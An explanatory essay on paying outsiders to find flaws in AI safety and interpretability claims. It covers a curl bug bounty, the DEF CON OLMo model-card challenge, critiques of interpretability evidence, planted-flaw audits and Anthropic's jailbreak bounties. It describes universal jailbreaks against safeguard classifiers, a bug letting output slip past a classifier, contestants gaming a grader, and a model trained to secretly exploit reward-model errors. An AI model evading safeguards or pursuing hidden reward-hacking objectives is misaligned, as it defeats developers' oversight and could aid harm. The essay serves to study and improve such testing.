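# Paying outsiders to find flaws in AI safety and interpretability claims

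## What it means to put a bounty on a claim

A bug bounty is a reward an organisation pays outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in its software. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that studies harm from automated systems, says hundreds of companies and public bodies run such programmes, including Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense. Most participants work through commercial platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle the reports and often the payments.

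Since 2018 researchers have proposed applying the same approach to artificial intelligence (AI), including to claims about AI systems. For example, a company may announce that its chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent, or a research group may report that it has found the part of a model that tracks whether a sentence is true. Customers, regulators and other researchers rely on such claims but can rarely check them. A flaw bounty is a standing offer to pay any eligible outsider who shows that a stated claim is false or unsupported. The sponsor is the organisation that offers and pays the bounty, and often it also made the claim. The reporter is the outsider who submits an alleged flaw, and the adjudicator is whoever rules on the submission.

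Most data on bounties comes from software, and no one appears to have completed a bounty programme aimed at claims about models' internals in general, so this section starts with software.

### The life of one bounty report

curl is a free program and code library for moving data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installed copies. In 2020 its lead developer introduced a serious bug, which he later dissected in public (Daniel Stenberg's *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) is the account). curl can send traffic through a go-between computer, a SOCKS5 proxy, and the proxy accepts website names of at most 255 bytes. Given a longer name, curl was supposed to look up the address itself. On a slow connection, the variable that recorded this switch slipped back to its old value. curl then copied the overlong name into a block of memory that could be too small for it, and overwrote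 whatever lay next door.

Jay Satiro reported the flaw through HackerOne on 30 September 2023. Under HackerOne's outline of the process, quoted in *AI Safety Bounties* by the think tank Rethink Priorities, reporters explain what the bug is, what it affects and how severe it is, and give the steps developers need to reproduce it. Next comes triage, the first sorting of reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and out of scope. A duplicate describes a flaw that someone has already reported or that the sponsor already knew about. The scope is the written rules on which systems and kinds of flaw can earn payment. Under curl's disclosure policy, only a handful of trusted people can see a HackerOne report at this stage.

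Anyone could confirm the flaw by running code. According to curl's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545* (2023), the program overwrites memory when the handshake with the proxy is slow enough, the name is longer than the memory buffer, and the buffer is smaller than 65,541 bytes. The project rated the flaw's severity "high". Satiro had also written the patch, which makes curl return an error when a name is too long, and the team added a test for the case. On 3 October the project warned the people who package curl for operating systems, and on 11 October it released the repaired version and the advisory together.

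The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for flaws in widely used software, paid Satiro $4,660 and the curl project $1,165, an 80/20 split. It was the largest curl bounty up to then. The bug had been in the code for 1,315 days when Satiro reported it, and the project published the report eleven days later. In HackerOne's outline, the company pays once its developers confirm the bug. At curl, reporters could claim the money only after the project had closed and published the report, as Stenberg explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026.

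The advisory had described curl's command-line tool as "not vulnerable" in its normal configuration, because its buffer was large enough. A researcher known as RyotaK then pointed out that a large buffer prevented the overflow but still allowed another attack, in which a crafted name made the proxy connect to a destination of the attacker's choosing and send it data. The new version already rejected names that long, so the code needed no further change. But RyotaK had found a flaw in the advisory's claim, and the project added a paragraph to the advisory.

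### Four kinds of claim

Four kinds of statement about AI are candidates for a flaw bounty. The examples are invented.

- A safeguard claim is a claim that some protection holds: "No single method gets our model to answer all ten of these questions about biological weapons."
- An interpretability claim is about what a model's internal parts represent or do: "This pattern of activity inside the model causes it to refuse harmful requests."
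- A measurement claim is a claim that a test or detector measures what its makers say: "Our detector flags 95% of the answers in which the model is lying."
- A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use: "This model can run unattended on our servers, because it lacks the skill to disable its monitor and the monitor catches everything else we worry about."

A safety case usually has claims of the other kinds as its premises. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write such arguments in standard notations, such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation (Brundage et al., 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*). Laying out the argument this way gives a reporter more to challenge, because they can dispute a premise or show that the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true.

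### What changes when the target is a statement

Satiro's bug either overwrote memory or it didn't, but the claim about the hypothetical lie detector can be wrong in several ways. It may be false, if an outsider repeats the test and the detector flags honest answers as often as lies. It may be overstated, if the detector catches only 80% of lies. Or it may be true only in the tested setting, such as short answers in English, and fail on long answers in Hindi.

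Or the claim may be true and badly supported. Suppose the makers tried the detector on 20 lies and it flagged 19, or 95%. A detector that really catches 80% of lies would flag 19 or more out of 20 about 7% of the time, so the test does little to distinguish a very good detector from a fairly good one. A reporter who points this out is criticizing the evidence and has no malfunction to show. The criticism stays correct even if a larger test later confirms the 95%.

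Existing channels for reporting AI flaws have little room for reports that a claim is weakly supported. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. It compares 12 reporting systems and sorts what each accepts into vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents. A weakly supported claim about a well-behaved model doesn't fit any of these categories.

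*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest precedent for a bounty on a claim, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Participants had to show that the behaviour of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, contradicted its model card, the document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. The institute had to write a new card first, because participants could not show that the model violated its intent unless that intent was stated. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims lofty, so the payouts don't show how often an ordinary model card is wrong.

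One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily and made some of it up. The adjudicators accepted the flaw and amended the card to exclude legal advice, but nobody changed the model. In software this would look like an evasion, and it does have a drawback, since OLMo kept giving legal advice to anyone who asked. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make harm much less likely among "responsible users", but they did not measure this. Their expectation is plausible for users who read model cards. For someone deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo, the corrected card was probably more useful than a patch to a few bad answers.

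Most participants were used to hunting software bugs and began by submitting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They usually sent one prompt with one bad answer. One working exploit is enough in software, but a language model's output varies and some failures are expected, so one bad answer may fall within the failure rate that the claim already allows. The adjudicators wanted evidence of systematic failure, and lack of it was their most common reason for rejecting a report. OpenAI had the same problem in its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing of value from the entries. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for a set of examples pointing to one problem.

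How much a single counterexample proves depends on the claim's wording. One method that works is enough to refute "No single method works." Refuting "The filter blocks 98% of harmful requests" takes a fair sample, and no number of hand-picked failures can replace it.

A claim also has to make clear which system it describes. OLMo came with a separate filter, WildGuard, and while processing reports the DEF CON adjudicators discovered that their set-up used it more permissively than they had expected. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, the system told OLMo to refuse and let it try again, whereas a stricter set-up would have inserted a fixed refusal. Participants couldn't see this. Some of the failures they found came from how OLMo and WildGuard were combined, so a claim about WildGuard alone might still have been true.

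### Where the proposal came from

According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), two articles suggested bounties for bias in AI systems in 2018. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues extended the idea to safety and tied it to claims. They argued that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, for examining a developer's systems, and that bounties would make claims about those systems more likely to be "verified or refuted". They mentioned interpretability only in a parenthesis, as something bounties might also cover. They also warned that some properties are hard to discover even with a bounty, that there may be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance, and that a badly specified prize can draw people into useless work.

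In 2021 the security company Corellium offered researchers $5,000 grants and a year's free use of its iPhone-simulation platform to check Apple's claims about its plan to scan users' photos for child abuse material, as 9to5Mac reported in *Corellium will pay for security researchers to check Apple CSAM claims* (2021). Strictly speaking, this wasn't a bounty, because the grants didn't depend on finding a flaw. But the money was for checking a vendor's claims, and it came from another company.

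Twitter ran the first bias bounty the same year. It gave participants the code that cropped pictures on its site and its published analysis of that code's bias, and offered $7,000 in prizes for harms the analysis had missed. Kucenko and colleagues found only four more bias bounty programmes by the end of 2024, all built on short contests.

The Algorithmic Justice League examined the Twitter contest in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, a January 2022 report by Josh Kenway, Camille François and three colleagues. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, and Kenway and colleagues objected that this steered participants away from harms to small groups. More broadly, they warned that a bounty can't supply the "digestive systems" organisations need to rank, assess and act on the findings they receive. They also noted that bounty platforms usually let the sponsor keep a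 report secret, and that the platforms' funding inclines them to take the sponsor's side. They therefore called for a guarantee of some form of public disclosure, which Smith (2022) lists in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* among the report's main points.

In the first half of 2023, Rethink Priorities considered AI safety bounties as a way to reduce catastrophic risk and judged them worth a trial, at $50,000 to $500,000 per programme. Its favourite design is close to a bounty on a claim. An independent organisation would test a model for dangerous abilities and publish its findings, and members of the public could then win up to $1 million for drawing out abilities beyond those reported. Each prize would show that the published assessment had underestimated the model's abilities. In the second design, a developer's panel of experts would judge contests with prizes of up to $10,000. In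 the third, trusted testers would be invited to examine private systems for up to $100,000.

The think tank was less sure that bounties would stay worthwhile as models improved, and it set out the risks:

- Reporters who would have posted an alarming example in public may hand it to the developer in confidence, and the public loses a warning.
- A search for dangerous abilities may set one loose, for instance if someone tests whether a model can copy itself and does so on the open internet.
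- Techniques for extracting dangerous instructions may spread from reporters to people who will use them.
- Testers with deeper access may leak training details or the model itself.

These risks differ across the four kinds of claim. Someone who shows that a safeguard fails against questions about pathogens may end up with a usable recipe, a danger that doesn't arise from showing that a lie detector was tested on too few lies. Secrecy is a danger in both cases, because people keep relying on a claim until they learn it has failed.

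OpenAI, meanwhile, had decided against paying for safety findings. Its first bug bounty, which OpenAI (2023) announced that April with rewards from $200 to $20,000, covered security flaws only. The company's explanation, in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to send them through a separate form. (It opened a bounty for some safety issues in March 2026.)

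When the target is a claim, the part of the objection about fixing is weaker than the part about discreteness. The Allen Institute corrected its model card during the two-day event, and Brundage and colleagues had argued in 2020 that a sponsor might sensibly pay for reports of problems with no ready fix, because accurate documentation is valuable in itself. The DEF CON adjudicators dealt with discreteness by holding reporters to a written claim and asking for a pattern of failures, but this made each of the 200 reports what McGregor and colleagues call a "mini-peer review". That experience supports OpenAI's further point that safety issues take a great deal of specialist research to investigate.

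## What can be wrong with an interpretability claim

Checking the DEF CON reports took expert time, even though anyone could type a question into OLMo and read the answer. Claims about a model's internals are harder to check, because the evidence is measurements of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the researcher making the claim usually chooses what to measure. Developers increasingly act on such claims. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved and to catch problems that the models' written reasoning doesn't show.

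### What researchers assert

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from many other units and outputs a single number, its activation (Feucht and Bau 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). Training sets the strengths of the connections, and nobody decides in advance what any neuron is for. The researcher Chris Olah compares finding out what the neurons do to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

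The simplest interpretability claim is that a neuron stands for a concept, such as song titles, and is active when the text is about that concept. Researchers make the same claim about directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and about learned features. To get learned features, they train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of components, only a few of which can be active at once.

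A circuit claim is that a small set of components and connections performs most of the computation a model uses for a task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. A probe claim is that a small classifier, trained on activations from labelled examples, can detect a state of the model such as deception.

Much of the evidence for interpretability claims is correlational, where researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they share. Interventions such as activation patching give stronger evidence. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably helps to recall where landmarks are.

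The correlations that probes find can mislead. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that an activation can track a concept closely and still have little or no effect on what the model does with that concept. Suppose every lie in a deception probe's training set is about money. The probe may learn to detect talk of money, score well on similar examples, and miss a lie about medicine. Someone who only wants to use the probe as an alarm needs to know how often it is right on new kinds of text. Claiming that the probe has found the mechanism of deception also requires evidence from interventions.

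### Patterns that turn up anywhere

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT, a public language model from Google, depended on the text they fed the model. When they used 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most asked about the meanings of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events with dates, and the sentences from novels that did so were about something else.

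To see how common this was, the researchers took 25 random neurons and 33 random directions and, for each, collected the ten sentences that activated it most in one of four text collections. They mixed in 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which sets were random. Both found one for 80% of the neurons and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real. But they also both found one for 82% of the random directions, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

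Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together and each text collection fills its own region of the space of activations. The extreme end of almost any direction therefore holds a cluster of similar sentences, which changes with the collection. A claim that "neuron 221 encodes song titles" held for Quora text but not for English in general. Later researchers have tried to guard against this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, drew each neuron's top examples from at least two sub-collections of a large, mixed body of text. That lowers the risk, though two sources can still share a bias.

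Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions as a baseline, and the same idea later exposed a problem with learned features. Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features, too many to read by hand, so researchers have a language model write an explanation of each one and then test whether the explanation predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized parameters. A random network has learned nothing, so its features should have scored much worse.

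In many settings, the scores didn't separate trained models from randomised ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the two versions overlapped. A control that gave each word a fresh random code every time it appeared scored near chance, so the test could produce a failing score. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found that the scores did separate the two.

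The random networks' features were probably real but shallow. They tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words) and, unlike the trained models' features, didn't become more general in later layers. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models. Their result undermines a narrower claim, that a high average score shows the features reflect something the model learned.

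### Interventions that mislead

Interventions are supposed to settle what correlation can't, but they can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

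The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ changes with the input but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is connected to the output but is always zero.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of h that lies along v, so the new activation is h + ((h′ − h)·v)v, where h′ is the activation on the other input. Suppose x = 1 and x′ = 5, and we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. The difference h′ − h is (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, which is what a researcher would expect if v carried the input. But the patch produced this output by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, a pathway the network never uses.

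Makelov and colleagues then found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a public language model from 2019. The model had to finish sentences like "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in layer 8 that seemed to carry the order of the names. This method learns a direction by trial and correction. Patching along the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

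At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer have no connection to anything later. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of their direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the same check, the effect of a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. So the search method can find directions the model uses, but finding a direction that has an effect doesn't show that the model uses it.

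Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion". They saw the extra pathway as a fact about how the network represents information, which a good method should find. They also doubted that there was a finding to explain, since the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues replied that a preference can halve without the change being important. For example, if patching lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model has lost about half its preference by this measure.

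Wu and colleagues' most technical objection was that the check also rejects good directions. They applied it to h₃ in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as sound. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaled, it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden values, and the output is 2×1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap, but here it closes the gap. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. An outsider could have worked out by hand, and reported, that the check can't separate good from bad directions in the small network because it passes both.

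*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the dispute as one about the goals of explanation. The direction from layer 8 might qualify as an explanation if it only has to predict and control the model's output, but not if it has to describe how the model normally works. The claims "patching here changes the answer" and "the model stores name order here" therefore need different evidence.

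Tests on the same name-completion task exposed a weakness in how researchers grade circuits. Researchers switch off everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. The best-known circuit for this task scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable settings. They switched off connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or made the replacement at every word instead of selected ones. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. The combination closest to what the circuit's discoverers had proposed typically scored well over 100%.

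Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 0.1 points above it on another. For the circuit alone, the differences are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 500%)/2, or 288%. In the real data, the percentages for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands.

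Anyone who follows the original method should get 87% again, so the figure is not a mistake. But the claim that "the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour" is incomplete unless it specifies the method. Miller and colleagues also argue that the choice of method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero destroys even the information that the next word should be a name, whereas replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves it.

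### Several explanations at once

More than one circuit can pass the same strict test equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They gave it only two hidden layers of three neurons so that they could try every possible circuit. A network could compute XOR from simpler logical steps in more than one way, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

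Researchers found 85 circuits in one network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed, which made 45,543 explanations in all. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as they would if the network were running that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

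The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, and real language models do many tasks, so the problem may be milder in them. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one in their experiments.

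Whether a second circuit that passes every test exposes a flaw depends on what was claimed. It refutes "this is how the network computes XOR" if that means there is no other way, but it is consistent with "this circuit reproduces the network's behaviour". Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues allow that interpretability may have to accept something similar.

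### Are single neurons understandable?

In late 2026 researchers argued over a claim whose truth depends almost entirely on definitions. For several years much of the field had treated single neurons as unreadable, because many respond to apparently unrelated things, and had turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that this was a mistake. The essay counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

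Better tools, newer models and the way neurons are counted each account for some of that difference. One neuron in the audit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general. Whether that counts as one concept or two depends on how far down the list of activations the reader goes and how broad a concept may be. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the 90% as a rough indication. Someone who applied stricter rules and got 60% would have measured something different, so their result wouldn't show that the 90% was an error.

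In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, supported the case for neurons with a different definition, one that includes what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but its one effect on the output is to make the word "John" more likely.

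Shone and Dunlap sampled occasions on which a neuron was active and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of them. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90% figure, because Cammarata counted poles rather than occasions.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, avoids some of these problems by testing predictions. A second model was given a written description of each neuron and asked whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. An outsider could try to refute that claim, although random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" will separate a passage about Denver from a recipe, but might not separate it from a passage about Utah. The choice of text matters more generally, as testingthewaters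 (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. That response to Goodfire returns to the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

Tigges and colleagues also reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group of outsiders writing as inneratom-ai (2026), soon tested how many neurons 23 open models need if their error may rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore "cleaner" only by share, and a person tracing a computation has to deal with the number. The group plans to test the 90% figure next with a labelling study, and will first have to decide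 what counts as one job.

Other evidence on neurons is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. These results can all be correct, since they concern different networks and measures. A bounty on the claim that "most neurons are understandable" would pay people to argue about definitions unless it specified the model, the text, the test and the pass mark in advance.

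### What an outsider would have needed

The five main criticisms above all appeared as ordinary research, and a paid outsider could have produced any of them. The table gives rough compute estimates based on model and dataset sizes.

| Flaw | What the reporter would submit | Access | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading changes with the text (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | The same neuron's top sentences from several collections | Public model and public text | Minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) |
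| A random network scores as well (Heap and colleagues) | The same scores for a randomised copy | Model weights and the scoring method | About 8 GPU-hours for one layer of the largest model, plus scoring |
| The patch uses an unrelated pathway (Makelov and colleagues) | The effect with the disconnected part removed | Model weights and the claimed direction | Probably under an hour on one GPU |
| The score depends on the method (Miller and colleagues) | The score under other reasonable settings | Model weights, the circuit and the test sentences | Probably a few hours on one GPU |
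| Rival explanations fit equally well (Méloux and colleagues) | A second explanation that passes the same tests | Model weights and the pass criteria | A laptop for a tiny network; a full search of a large one is infeasible |

The random-network comparison is the most expensive, and it costs tens of dollars in GPU rental. Running 100 million tokens through a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 2 × 6.9 billion × 100 million, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸, operations. A sparse autoencoder of the size Heap and colleagues used has about 2.1 billion weights for one layer, and training it on the same text takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ more. Doing both for a trained and a randomised model takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about seven and a half hours on a data-centre GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

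Compute is therefore a small part of the cost. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed two people to read 87 sets of sentences, and finding the error in the argument over patching took someone who knew linear algebra and cared enough to redo the calculation by hand. Access is a bigger obstacle. All five teams worked on public models or on networks they had trained themselves. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model can't repeat any of these tests on it, so a bounty on a claim about a private model would have to include access to its activations.

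### Planting the answer

In each of these cases, the researchers had no known correct answer to check their claim against. For example, nobody knows independently what neuron 221 is for. Planted ground truth provides a known answer, because someone builds a property into a model and testers who don't know what it is try to find it.

For a competition at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared in the picture. Entrants built tools to visualise what the network had learned, and the organisers scored the tools by whether crowd workers could identify the triggers from the visualisations. The entries beat the previous record on the organisers' benchmark, but the organisers concluded that it was still hard to help people find such triggers reliably.

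In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model with a hidden objective. The model first learned about errors in reward models, the automated graders used in training, and then learned to exploit those errors. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the graders favoured this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then looked for what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective by using sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

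Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The exercise therefore shows that such an audit can work, but gives little evidence of how often it would. It also can't separate the value of interpretability from the value of the training data, because the successful teams had both.

There are good reasons to expect success on planted flaws to carry over to natural ones. A tool that misses a planted flaw is unlikely to find one that nobody has described. Planted flaws may also use the same mechanisms as natural ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, and found that this later training reused functions that neurons already had.

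But planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones. Shone and Dunlap located the hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the model before the extra training. When the extra training had one narrow purpose, most of what changed was relevant. A flaw that emerges during ordinary training comes with many other changes, and there may be no version without the flaw to compare against. People who plant flaws also choose ones they can describe, whereas a natural flaw may affect many behaviours slightly.

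Testers also face an easier problem when they know that a flaw exists. Suppose a method flags 75% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If half of all models are flawed, 88% of the models it flags will be flawed. If only one in a hundred is flawed, that falls to 7%. An exercise with a single model that is known to be flawed can't measure how often the method flags sound ones.

Which circuit counts as correct can depend on how the tester intervenes on the model. Miller and colleagues studied tiny models that researchers had compiled directly from a written program, so the correct circuit was supposedly known. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fall short on these models. But the reference circuit included connections that mattered only if the tester set activations to zero, while the three methods replaced activations with those from other inputs. All three found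 the correct circuit perfectly when the reference circuit matched their way of intervening.

On balance, failure to find planted flaws is more informative than success. A method or pool of reporters that can't find them is unlikely to do better on flaws nobody designed. Success shows only that they can find flaws of roughly the planted kind, given similar access and a strong hint that a flaw exists. A sponsor could still use planted flaws to test its reporters and adjudicators before it offers money for finding flaws in a claim that nobody knows to be right or wrong.

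## Bounties on safeguards, and what an unclaimed prize shows

Companies have already paid outsiders to test one kind of claim, that a safeguard resists universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model past its safeguards on many forbidden questions. Developers worry about this more than a single bad answer because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them. A winning jailbreak refutes the claim, but an unclaimed prize is harder to interpret.

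### Anthropic's first trial

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The safeguard used two extra models, called classifiers, to read what the user types and what the chatbot writes, and to cut off anything that looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

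Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, described the system's design to them, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many points. Payment increased with the number of answers that passed. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

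No participant succeeded on all ten questions. Participants sent in 113 reports, nine of which succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

The usual summary of this trial is 183 active participants and over 3,000 hours. "Active" meant that someone had sent at least 15 queries and that the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" reflects the low end of the interval. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the whole estimate.

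The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product. A safeguard that refused everything would never be broken in a contest, so a result like this means little without the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, collecting points for answers that were less useful than they looked.

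One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier itself had worked. As with OLMo and its filter, the exclusion is fair only if the claim is about the classifier and not the whole system.

### The public demo

Anthropic ran a second test, open to everyone, from 3 to 10 February 2025. The figures are on its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper.

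| | First trial | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Entry | By invitation | Open to anyone |
| Safeguard | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Revised classifiers |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after grading | Repeated feedback from an automatic grader |
| Main prizes | Up to $15,000 a report, with part payment | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first pass on all eight questions |
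| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The revised system was apparently the one that had raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in Anthropic's tests. It held for five days, and then four participants passed all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline universal one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had announced the prizes only on the third day. It paid all four, although two had not qualified.

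The demo differed too much from the earlier trial to show that the same safeguard had first held and then failed. It had fewer questions on a narrower subject, gave quicker feedback, and used a different system that refused far less. Anthropic says the grader made the attackers' task easier than in reality, where someone could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have repaired them.

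The headcounts also measure different things, because Anthropic counted people by effort in the first trial and by success in the second. Of the 13,960 people who tried the demo, the 339 were those who had passed at least one question. They accounted for just over 300,000 of the more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic later blurred the two trials by referring to a single bounty programme "in which one universal jailbreak was found".

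### Four more safeguards

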